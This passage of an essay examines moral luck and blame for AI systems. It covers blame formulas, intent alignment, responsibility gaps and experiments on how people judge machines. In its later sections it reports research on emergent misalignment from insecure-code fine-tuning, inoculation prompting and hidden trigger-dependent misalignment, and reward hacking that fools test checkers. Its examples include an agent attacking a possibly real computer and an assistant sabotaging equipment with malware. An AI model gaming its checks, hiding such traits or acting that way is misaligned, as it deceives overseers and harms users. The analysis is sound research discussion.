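Adams's theory might be easier for a machine to satisfy. He required that a blameworthy attitude respond to rich enough information. Models learn from an enormous amount of writing about right and wrong, and on Adams's view, not having chosen their training would not excuse them. But a model would still need to have attitudes, and Keshet denies that models have them.

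### Intentions as patterns of behaviour

Someone who agrees with Keshet about blame can still assess an AI system's intentions in a thinner sense. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted it if it could not affect Rufus, but would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

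We can ask the same question about the agent that deleted records while clearing a disk. If it would have run the same command even if the records had been safe, because it wanted the space, the loss was a side effect. If it would have run a different command, the loss was part of the aim. This test applies whether or not the records mean anything to the agent.

The definition does require the agent to have probabilities and a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each possible state of the world is for the agent, and nobody can simply read these off a language model. Whether an agent intends an outcome can also depend on how an observer describes the case. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. The person who diverts it intends the man's death if the description treats the collision and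 the death as one event, but only the collision if the description separates them. Keshet might take this as a sign that such intentions belong to the observer, but the same ambiguity arises when a human pulls the lever.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) deliberately requires only minimal agency. He counts any action that results from a program running correctly as under the system's control. To be responsible for an outcome, the system must also have caused it and must believe that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently, which is enough to rule out a thermometer. Beckers takes this responsibility to be necessary but not sufficient for blame, and he does not claim that AI systems deserve resentment.

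### A formula for degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also give a formula for how blameworthy an act is for a particular harm. It compares the act with an alternative:

degree = (risk from the act − risk from the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

If the alternative is riskier than the act, the first bracket counts as zero, and if the alternative has a lower cost, its extra cost counts as zero. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest degree counts. Cost includes effort, time, distress and danger. We don't usually blame Bob for not giving up his own life to save Tom, although Tom was certain to die otherwise. N must be greater than the cost of any available action, and the larger N is, the less cost excuses the agent.

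Suppose that an AI agent is taking part in a security exercise and finds a computer it could attack. Like models in several incidents in 2026, it may be wrong about whether its target is real. It gives a 5% chance that the computer belongs to a real company and that the attack would harm it. The alternative is to stop and ask, which carries no risk and costs 2 units more because it delays the work. If N is 10, the degree is

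(0.05 − 0) × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.04

If asking also carried a 2% risk of harm, perhaps because the agent had to leave a program running while it waited, only the difference of 3 percentage points would count, and the degree would be 0.024.

The probabilities do not have to be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a driver who has had several beers and thinks he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In such cases they would use the probability that the person should have given. Suppose the security agent had seen a real company's name and customer records on the computer, and should have put the risk at 60%. The degree is then

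(0.60 − 0) × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.48

The second calculation makes the attack twelve times as blameworthy, and the difference reflects how badly the agent misjudged the evidence. We have to choose which probability to use, and if we always used the agent's own, training that made a system overconfident would also make it less blameworthy.

The formula does not include what happens after the act. If one copy of the agent attacks a hospital's computer and another, with the same evidence, attacks a dummy, both get the same score, whether 0.04 or 0.48. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call blameworthiness "purely prospective" because it depends on probabilities from before the act. Their formula therefore excludes what the moral luck debate calls luck in results.

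Results may still influence the people who estimate the numbers. Kneer and Machery's participants thought an accident more likely when they knew that the child had drowned (59% against 47%). Investigators who made the same mistake would give the security agent 0.47 after a disaster and 0.38 after a near miss. To avoid this, they would have to estimate the risk without knowing what happened, or from records made before the attack.

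Luck in circumstances also affects an agent's score. An equally reckless agent would score 0 if its exercise contained no real computers and it had good reason to know this. So would one whose reckless act made no difference to the risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this consequence in a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If it was certain that Black would succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, although he meant to kill. Talbert would object that Black's presence does not lessen Jones's contempt for Smith.

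Beckers finds a similar result unacceptable. If each of ten soldiers in a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, his own shot adds nothing to the risk, and none of them would count as responsible for the death. Beckers therefore adds that an agent can be responsible if it passed up a chance to make itself less likely to be the *cause* of the harm without making the harm more likely.

Beckers puts reducing the risk of harm first and avoiding being its cause second, and the order matters. In another of his examples, two assassins each have a switch connected to a bomb. The second thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his switch on, which would be enough to set off the bomb. If the second assassin turns his own switch on too, the explosion is certain, but he would be its cause only if the first switch stayed off, which has a 40% chance. If he leaves his switch off,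 he has a 60% chance of being a cause, because one of the detonators works only when his switch is off. An AI system in his position whose only rule was to avoid causing explosions would therefore turn the switch on and make the explosion certain.

Results matter in Beckers's definition, unlike in the formula for blameworthiness, because an agent is responsible for a harm only if the harm happened and the agent caused it. If two assassins shoot and the first bullet makes the victim collapse out of the path of the second, the second assassin is not responsible for the death, though Beckers says the act is still blameworthy. The degree of responsibility is 0 if the agent did not cause the harm. Otherwise, it is the amount by which the act raised the risk of harm, plus a weighted amount for how much it raised the chance of causing the harm. With a weight of 0.5 on the second amount, the security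 agent with the 5% estimate gets 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 if it harms a real company and 0 if it doesn't. A philosopher who accepts luck in scope but not in degree could use Beckers's definition to decide which harms an agent is responsible for and the blameworthiness formula to measure how bad its choice was.

### Trying to do what somebody wants

AI researchers face a related question when they define alignment, which roughly means that a system serves the people it is supposed to serve. Paul Christiano proposed in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018) that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, a definition researchers now call intent alignment. The principal is the person or organization the system acts for. In Christiano's example, a system thinks its principal likes apples and goes to buy some, but the principal prefers oranges. Christiano counts the system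 as aligned because it was trying to get what the principal wanted and was wrong only about which fruit that was.

We could define alignment by behaviour or results instead of intent. A system is aligned by behaviour if it does what its principal would approve of, and by results if things turn out as the principal wishes. Suppose a system buys oranges for a customer, but only to get a high rating. It is aligned by behaviour but not by intent. If a power cut at the warehouse spoils the oranges, it is not aligned by results either.

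A definition based on results is affected by every kind of luck, including the power cut, while one based on behaviour excludes the power cut but is still affected by luck in circumstances. The second system may never meet a situation in which it could get a high rating by cheating the customer, just as Nagel's coward may never meet danger, in which case its behaviour will look perfect. Researchers could ask how it would behave in situations it has not met, but they would have to decide which situations count, and Zimmerman's critics showed how quickly that list grows.

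Christiano's definition of alignment rules out luck in results and excuses honest mistakes. It still allows luck in constitution, because what a system is trying to do depends on its training, as a person's envy may depend on her upbringing. This is a problem only if alignment is supposed to be something a system deserves credit for. A developer who wants to know whether a system is safe to use has no reason to discount a bad aim because the system did not choose it.

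Christiano says that an intent-aligned system can still be dangerous. It might misunderstand an instruction or overlook a serious side effect. The security agent may have been trying to do exactly what its principal wanted when it attacked a computer that it should have recognized as real. It would then be intent-aligned and still score 0.48, because the formula measures how much risk the agent took, not what it was trying to do.

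Christiano admits his definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. Someone who accepts Keshet's argument could still use the definition by reading "trying" in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's way, as a claim about what the system would do if its acts had different effects.

### The people who build and use the system

Even if AI systems have no will, the people who build and use them do, and Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with those people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts hold people responsible only if they were causally connected to the outcome, could consider the possible consequences and acted freely. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as people become less able to control complex systems directly, it becomes less reasonable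 to hold them responsible for what the systems do. He called this the responsibility gap. Goetze's *Mind the Gap* lists among the gap's sources the causal distance between designers and eventual harms and the way large teams dilute each person's agency.

The Encyclopedia gives an example from before modern AI, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25. Over two years in the 1980s, it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. The investigators, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, found it hard to blame any one person, and each person's mistake might have killed nobody without the others. A careless software tester was therefore in the position of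 the driver with neglected brakes, except that the harm depended on other people's carelessness rather than on a child being on the crossing.

*Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the subject, defines such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people's robust intuitions require. On this definition, some gaps may come from the same reaction to harm that makes people blame the unlucky driver. Suppose two companies release equally careful systems, and only one of the systems kills somebody. People then look for a culprit only at that company, and cannot find one. In Williams's earlier example of the lorry driver, too, a child dies and nobody is to blame.

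Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism and Responsibility for AI*, accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is a cause for concern. He argues that consequences never make a difference to responsibility, and that what an AI system does is at best a consequence of what people did, so nobody is responsible for it. In his view, AI creates no problem that older technologies did not, and people can still justly be punished, have to account for themselves or owe reparations when a system causes harm. Demirtas rejects luck in results for everyone in *Drawing a Line*, and here he applies that position to developers. Others, including the 2025 chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that autonomous AI does not create a gap, and some point out that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness already cover most cases.

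*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) defends the common view that people are responsible even for harms that nobody was negligent in failing to foresee. In one imagined case, David, who manages a well-run care home, brings in robots that help residents to stand. Specialists have helped to make the robots safe, and each one adapts to its user. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a noisy lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

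Neither David nor the developers controlled what the robot did or knew that it would happen. Porter argues that they are responsible because they delegated the task to it. On her account, the people who delegate include both those who use the system on the ground, like David, and those who designed, constrained and approved it. In her terms, the harm is attributable to them, which makes them open to moral assessment. They are also to blame if they were negligent, if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk, or if they weighed only the severity and likelihood of the harm and left out moral values. Porter thinks that current systems cannot share this responsibility, but that a future one that learned to act out of genuine concern for others might bear a little of it.

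David now faces moral luck himself. Suppose another home buys the same robots after the same checks, and nobody there mows the lawn at the wrong moment. Only David has an injury attributable to him. But Porter bases blame on the decision to use the robots, and both managers made the same decision for the same purpose. On those grounds they are equally to blame, or equally blameless, so in her account luck affects what people must answer for but not whether they did wrong. Otsuka could add that both managers knowingly took a risk they could have declined, so if they were at fault, bad luck could fairly increase David's blame, whereas Tom did not choose the risk in the same way.

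Luck plays a smaller part for the developer than for either manager, because the developer's system runs so many times. Suppose an AI agent does serious harm once in a million tasks, and the tasks are independent. A customer who gives it a thousand tasks has about a 0.1% chance of seeing such a harm. Across ten million tasks, the developer should expect about ten, and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of seeing none. An accident is therefore weak evidence that a customer was careless, while the total number of accidents is good evidence of how safe the developer's system was when released. Very rare harms are an exception. If a disaster happens once in ten billion tasks, the developer has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing one in ten million tasks, so a clean record is hardly any evidence that the developer guarded against it.

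## Experiments in which machines are judged or do the judging

Keshet may be right that nobody can correctly blame a language model, but people still react to what machines do. Researchers measure these reactions much as Kneer and Machery measured reactions to Anna and Beth, except that they mainly vary who acts rather than how the story ends. Language models can also do the judging, for example by reviewing what an AI agent did and writing down a lesson for the next attempt.

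### A politician and an algorithm

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, ran dozens of experiments with 5,904 people in the United States. Participants were randomly assigned to read about either a person or a machine in otherwise identical stories. About 150 to 200 people judged each version, and no one saw both versions of a story. In one story, a driver digging up a building site goes through a grave without noticing it. People rated the action as more harmful and more wrong when an autonomous excavator did it than when a human driver did.

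The story closest to the problem of moral luck is about a tsunami approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Both options save 5,000 people on average. In one version the decision-maker takes the risk and many people die, in another the decision-maker takes the risk and everyone lives, and in a third the decision-maker saves half the town. The two risky versions involve the same choice and differ only in luck.

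When the gamble failed, people judged the politician much more favourably than the algorithm and were more likely to say that they would have done the same, though they thought the two had acted equally intentionally. This was one of the scenarios in which people, on average, rated the human's action as morally right and the machine's as wrong. People also rated the politician better when the gamble succeeded. When the decision-maker saved half the town, they rated the two alike for harm and morality. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

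Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see the politician as someone who tried to do the right thing, and the algorithm as a defective system that made an error. If so, people assess the politician's will and the algorithm's performance. But the politician was also rated better when the gamble succeeded, so the algorithm's poor ratings after a failure do not show that luck mattered more in its case. That would require a wider gap between ratings after success and after failure for the algorithm than for the politician.

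### Harm, intention and wrongness

Hidalgo and colleagues then looked for a pattern across the scenarios, using more than 27,000 individual responses. Participants had rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was. On a scale from 0 to 1, a wrongness of 0 meant extremely right, 0.5 neutral and 1 extremely wrong. The researchers fitted an equation of this form, together with a constant, separately for human and machine actions:

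wrongness = a × harm + b × intention + c × (harm × intention)

One version of the fit gave these coefficients:

| Who acted | Harm (a) | Intention (b) | Harm × intention (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |

The last term makes the effect of harm depend on how intentional the action seemed. In a pure accident, where intention is 0, going from no harm to extreme harm adds 0.18 to the wrongness of a person's action and about twice as much, 0.35, to the wrongness of a machine's. In a fully intentional action, the same change adds 0.182 + 0.513 = 0.70 for a person and 0.345 + 0.303 = 0.65 for a machine.

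Hidalgo and colleagues write that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In the *Scientific American* article "Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines," Hidalgo goes further and calls intent irrelevant when people judge machines.

The fitted equations support a weaker claim, that people judge both humans and machines largely by harm, and that a lack of intention excuses a human more than a machine. For an extremely harmful action, going from unintentional to fully intentional adds 0.35 to predicted wrongness if a person did it and 0.14 if a machine did, so intention matters less for machines but still matters. For actions that people rated above about 0.78 for intention, harm counts slightly more against a person than against a machine. Ratings of harm alone explained over 40% of the variation in wrongness for humans as well as machines, while ratings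 of intention alone explained no more than 2% for either. Intention explains so little on its own partly because some of the intentional actions were good, such as correcting an unfair admissions decision.

Hidalgo and colleagues admit that the equation involves a "heroic assumption", because knowing whether a person or a machine acted affects the ratings of harm and intention as well as the rating of wrongness. Someone may rate the damage as more harmful because they already disapprove of the excavator. Mediation analysis of the case of the mother who left her child by the bath had the same difficulty. Perceived harm is also not quite the same as an outcome, since people can disagree about how harmful a given result is.

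Whether people judge humans or machines more harshly also depends on the scenario. People tended to see human actions as either very intentional or hardly intentional, and machine actions as in between. They readily excused a driver who swerved to avoid a falling tree and hit a pedestrian, but attributed more intention to a self-driving car that did the same. When the scenario involved discrimination in hiring or university admissions, they judged the human more harshly.

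Hidalgo and colleagues say their principle would also explain an earlier finding by Bertram Malle and colleagues that people blame a robot for not diverting a runaway train to save more lives, but blame a human for diverting it. When Hidalgo's team asked 200 people the same questions, however, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

### Machines that seem able to plan

If people judge machines by outcomes because they think machines have no intentions worth assessing, describing a machine as more capable of planning should change how they judge it. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested this with 625 valid responses from British participants. Each participant read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four kinds of machine that differed in agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to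 feel). Participants then judged Alice's actions in nine scenarios, including the grave, the failed tsunami rescue and the swerving car.

The same sort of equation fitted the answers, though the differences between humans and machines were smaller than in the book. Describing the machine as having more agency brought people's judgments closer to their judgments of a human, while describing it as having more experience had no reliable effect. Zhang and colleagues give an equation for each case, and putting extreme values into them shows how large the difference is. Higher figures mean people would consider the action more wrong.

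| Action | Human | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm, no intention | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Extreme harm, full intention | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| No harm, full intention | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

People excused the high-agency machine for an accident nearly as much as they excused the human, and condemned it nearly as much for deliberate harm. They excused and condemned the low-agency machine less. Still, full intention added 0.22 to the wrongness of what the low-agency machine did, so people were not judging it only by results. Results also affected how they judged the human. A deliberate act that caused extreme harm scored 0.43 higher than one that caused none.

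These predictions come from a simple model that fits judgments of the machines poorly. Harm and intention explained about 51% of the variation in judgments of the human but only 27% for the machines, so people must also have been responding to something else. The high- and low-agency equations include only the coefficients that were significant in two different versions of the analysis.

The experiment shows that people do not judge machines in one fixed way, since a few words in a description can change how much an accident counts against a machine. Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing team could use this to steer public opinion after its product made a mistake. Participants only read about Alice, so the experiment did not test whether the new description would still affect people's judgments once they had dealt with the machine itself.

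In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated the minds of 14 real AI systems alongside animals, humans and other things. The agency ratings of several systems, including a self-driving car and the game-playing program AlphaZero, did not differ significantly from a chicken's. The rating of the highest-rated system, Cicero, did not differ significantly from a human toddler's. If the results for Alice also apply to these systems, people would have judged most of them more like the low-agency machine. The agents released in 2026 can plan and act for much longer, so people may see more agency in them and judge them differently.

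### Wrong actions and blameworthy machines

How much a machine is to blame is a separate question from how wrong its action was. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies of algorithmic decisions, with 1,153 participants, who judged how much blame the AI system, its developers and its users deserved.

In the first study, a simple explanation of the system's decision had no effect on blame. When the explanation showed that the system had discriminated, for instance by race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more, but not the system. The other two studies varied how harmful the decision seemed and how participants thought about AI. Blame for developers depended mostly on whether the decision seemed fair, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Across all three studies, neither fairness nor harmfulness had much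 effect on blame for the system.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people judge machines by their outcomes. If they did, they should blame a machine more when its decision does more harm. The two sets of experiments differ in both their scenarios and their questions, so they do not flatly contradict each other. People may think an algorithm's decision was worse because it did more harm, without thinking the algorithm deserves more blame. That would reverse the pattern Cushman found for humans, where harm affected judgments of blame much more than judgments of wrongness.

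Participants' blame did depend on whether they thought a machine was the kind of thing one could blame. Those who thought it was not chose not to blame it, and the rest blamed it as much as they blamed the developers and users. An average rating of blame for machines therefore combines two groups who disagree about whether machines can be blamed at all, which is a more basic question than luck. Lima and colleagues tried to make the system seem more autonomous in their third study but did not succeed, so they inferred this split from participants' written reasons. Some people may have first decided how they felt about the decision, then given a general view about machines to justify it.

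*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reviews two other experiments that come closer to testing luck in results. In a study by Hong, 248 people read about car accidents in which the victim either survived or died. They blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and they assigned more blame when the victim died. Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people stories in which a human, an AI system or a corporation made a decision that put others at risk. People were less willing to blame the AI system when the outcome was bad than when it was neutral.

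Stuart and Kneer think that a bad outcome sends people looking for a human to blame, such as the system's creator. This is the responsibility gap from the blamer's point of view. Lima and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because harm and unfairness increased blame for people but hardly affected blame for machines. Hong's result fits less easily, though people may find it harder to think of another culprit when a self-driving car hits somebody than when an organization acts on an algorithm's advice. Either way, a bad outcome does not simply add to the blame a machine receives, as the slogan implies it does.

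### One system's act and the others' reputation

People may also judge machines for things that other machines did. Manoli and colleagues ran two experiments, with 720 and 684 participants, about an assistant in an office. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues cannot do their work, and many employees are scolded for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant follows the normal procedure to download software it needs, and nothing special happens.

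In the first experiment, participants read about misconduct by either a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant. They then expected more immoral behaviour from that assistant and from others of the same kind, and thought that both deserved less moral concern. The effects were about equal for chatbots and humans. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs or humans in general. The misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but did not affect their opinion of humans when Ezal was human.

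Because the assistant that did harm also intended to, the experiments do not show whether people were responding to its will or to the result. They do show that luck can affect what people think of a system that has done nothing, since participants formed a worse opinion of AIs in general after one assistant did harm. Some of this generalization would be reasonable. If two assistants run on the same model, what one does is good evidence about what the other might do, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that another company trained differently.

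A careful developer could therefore lose customers because a rival's system misbehaved. This is luck in who gets a fair judgment, as with the two men in the captions, one described as finding food and the other as looting it. Verdicts on individuals were less consistent. People judged the chatbot assistant more harshly than the human one in the first experiment, but judged the AI called Ezal less harshly than the human Ezal in the second.

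### Models that know how the story ended

According to Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), Guilherme Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility with language models as the participants. The models also showed hindsight bias, and the effects were much larger than in people.

Almeida and colleagues (2024) tested models much older than those people use now, so the size of the effect may have changed. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgments shifted when the models saw a patient's complete clinical timeline, including what happened later. This suggests that hindsight still affects models, but the clinical task differs from judging legal responsibility, so the study does not replicate the earlier experiment.

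*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) counts it as hindsight bias when a model's estimate moves towards the true value in the test condition. A model that passed this test could still show outcome bias.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Developers increasingly let AI agents write lessons from their own runs and read them before later ones. An agent that made a sound choice but was unlucky may judge the choice a mistake and advise later runs to choose differently. On 9 October 2026, Nakayashiki tested 11 current models to see whether this happens.

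Nakayashiki created 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost but differed in reliability. A log might show that one tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the other in 145 (60%).

1. A script supplied the record of a previous run, in which an agent had used either the better or the worse tool. Nakayashiki assigned the result, so that a run with either tool could succeed or fail with a temporary error.
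2. A model read this record and wrote a lesson from it. It followed the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for building an agent's memory, which uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure.
3. A new session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one saved memory, and named the tool it would use first. The memory was either the lesson from that run, the lesson from a run with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact or a bare order to use the worse tool.

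One temporary failure gives the new session almost no evidence about the tools. In the example, it lowers the better tool's record from 202 out of 240 to 202 out of 241, a fall of about a third of a percentage point, and the other tool remains more than 20 points behind. The lesson adds no evidence, because the model wrote it from a run whose result the new session already has.

After the better tool failed by chance, models that had the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was only 0.4% when the lesson was replaced by an irrelevant fact or by a lesson written from a success, so the failure alone did not put them off the better tool. The lesson alone did not either, since models that read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had succeeded chose the worse one in only 0.2% of cases.

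The models' written reasons suggest how this happened. In one case, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson to switch to the other tool when the first one fails during a run. The next session applied this advice at the start of a new run, where it made no sense. Nakayashiki printed only a few such examples and did not count how often lessons went wrong in this way.

In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect in those tasks was about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 points in the other half. Without the statement, a recent failure might be a sign that the tool is still broken, so avoiding the tool is not a clear mistake. The smaller figure is therefore the better measure of how far bad luck led the models into error.

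Good luck did not make models noticeably more likely to choose the worse tool. After that tool succeeded by chance, they chose it again in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson from that success, compared with 0.3% when given an irrelevant fact. The log gave them plenty of reason to distrust the tool, and after a success they were not asked what had gone wrong. After a failure, they were told to think about why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that somebody made a mistake. Nakayashiki offers this as a possible explanation but did not test it separately.

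The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, whichever lesson they read. With the lesson from the failure, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the worse tool in about 5% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in about 3%. Nakayashiki's analysis put the effect below 10 points for these five models, and the other six accounted for most of the average effect.

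Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a three-sentence note asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome, which is the question Enoch would ask about the basketball coach. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the six models chose the worse tool after a chance failure. When given an irrelevant fact instead of a lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 4.3% of cases, and the other five models never did.

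| Model | Original lesson | Single instruction | Added note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

Across all 11 models, the note reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%, and the single instruction reduced it to 3.1%. By the criterion Nakayashiki fixed in advance, the note helped three of these six models and the single instruction helped five. Neither helped Mistral Large 4.

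*Lessons from Luck* is a preprint by a single author, Nakayashiki, and no outside human reviewer had assessed it. Nakayashiki did most of the work with the help of language models, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the models tested. However, Nakayashiki published the plan, tasks and analysis code before the main run, and a fixed rule scored the answers, so neither the author nor a model could choose the scoring afterwards.

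The design has more serious limits. A model read one lesson once, could only name one of two tools, and never carried out the task. Agents that collect hundreds of lessons might repeat their mistakes more often, or might gather enough evidence to correct them. Each model also read only its own lessons, so we cannot tell whether Qwen 3.8 Max writes worse advice than Claude Opus 5.5 or follows bad advice more readily.

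The study measures a choice between tools, and nobody in it deserves blame. That choice is closer to basketball coaches changing their line-ups after narrow defeats than to people blaming an unlucky driver. A model that ignored a chance failure here might still judge a person by the result of their action. All the failures were also temporary errors that did not indicate the tool's future reliability. An instruction that teaches a model to disregard bad luck might also teach it to disregard the failures of a tool that has really broken, and Nakayashiki did not test for this. Training raises a related problem when it rewards only results, but it changes the model itself and not just the notes it reads.

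## Tests that change a model's training or its circumstances

Zimmerman blamed people for what they would have done in situations they never faced, and his critics doubted that there were any such facts. Nobody can send the man in Argentina back to Germany to find out what he would have done there, but researchers can come closer to answering that kind of question about a language model. They can train two copies of one model on different examples to test how far its dispositions depend on luck in its training. They can also put one model through thousands of simulated situations that differ in a single detail to test how far its record depends on luck in its circumstances.

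These tests measure how often a model does harm, because sampling can make identical runs turn out differently. Suppose a model does harm in 30% of runs in one situation and in none in another. If it has only faced the second, its clean record is due to its circumstances, and we can say that it would have done harm in about 30% of runs in the first. The tests measure this luck but don't settle whether it should affect how we judge the model.

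Luck in constitution is harder to test than luck in circumstances. A person could have grown up differently, but it is less clear that a model could have been trained differently and still been the same model. Zimmerman made an exception for traits without which a person would not be that person, and a model's training may be essential to it in the same way. We can avoid this difficulty by asking about the model that both differently trained copies started from. The closest human parallel is the twins Stöhr and Yufe, but their childhoods differed in almost everything, while researchers can change one sentence in the training examples and keep the rest the same.

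### The same code in two settings

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models then wrote insecure code, but also began to behave in toxic ways when asked about other things. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment because the bad behaviour spreads far beyond the examples.

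Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and this did not have the same effect. Neither did insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a class. The vulnerabilities alone therefore cannot explain the change. The assistant did much the same thing in both sets of insecure examples, but in one it gave a student what he asked for, and in the other it gave an unsuspecting user a program that somebody could break into. Strawson similarly compares someone who treads on his hand by accident with someone who does it out of malice.

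One possible explanation is that training strengthens whatever would have made the examples likely. Imagine that 95% of the starting model's answers are in the style of a careful assistant and 5% in the style of a malicious one. The careful assistant puts vulnerabilities into code unasked 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. When vulnerable code appears unasked, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from the malicious style:

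(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.025 / 0.0345 ≈ 0.72

If a teacher asked for the code, both styles would supply it, say 90% of the time, and the probability of the malicious style would stay at 5%. So training on the unrequested code, unlike training on the requested code, would favour the malicious style in every kind of conversation. The numbers are invented, and a real model has no list of styles with percentages, so the calculation shows only why the setting could matter so much.

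This is the reasoning of the epistemic argument, but here the inference has a further effect. An observer who wrongly decides that a driver was careless doesn't change the driver, whereas training changes the model to fit the inference. If a developer's software accidentally dropped the sentence about the class from every example, the same starting model could come out broadly harmful. The model would have had no control over this, which makes it a nearly pure case of constitutive luck.

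### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Developers can use the same effect to protect a model. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training in a way the developers did not intend, such as writing code that passes the given tests but fails on everything else. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour like this, but changed the prompts to ask for it explicitly. Across four settings, the models picked up less of the undesired behaviour, with little loss in the abilities the training was meant to teach.

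Wichers and colleagues also found that a prompt protects better if it strongly brings out the bad behaviour before fine-tuning begins. This may be because training adjusts a model more when the model gave an example a low probability. A common measure of this improbability is −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gave the example. If the model would write the trick code 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, the instruction lowers the measure from 6.6 to 0.15. The instruction already makes the code likely, so the model has little left to learn from the code about how to behave in general.

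The protection is incomplete, however. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), every example of insecure code came with a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's request) telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models misbehaved under some harmless system prompts, especially one that encouraged them to be politically incorrect. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes the risk to users that the bad behaviour will return if somebody restores the training phrase or something close to it.

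So inoculation can turn luck in constitution into luck in circumstances. A model with this hidden trait resembles the man in Argentina, who has a clean record because the occasion to do wrong never arose. Unlike him, the model can be tested by developers who know the phrase and put it back in the prompt. They can also train the model to answer with the phrase as it does without it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* examines this remedy. But the politically incorrect prompt was not the training phrase, so a developer who tested only that phrase would have missed its effect.

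### Rewards that see only results

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so bad examples can arise without anybody writing them. If a program scores each attempt only by its result, a sound solution gets no more credit than a lucky guess or a trick that got past the checker.

Luck does limited damage in training, because training averages over many attempts. If guessing works 10% of the time and careful work 60%, careful work is rewarded six times as often, and the lucky guesses soon stop mattering. Tomasik relied on this averaging when he let Mariko learn from her results over many fish. Averaging does not remove dishonest success, because a trick that the checker cannot detect is rewarded nearly every time.

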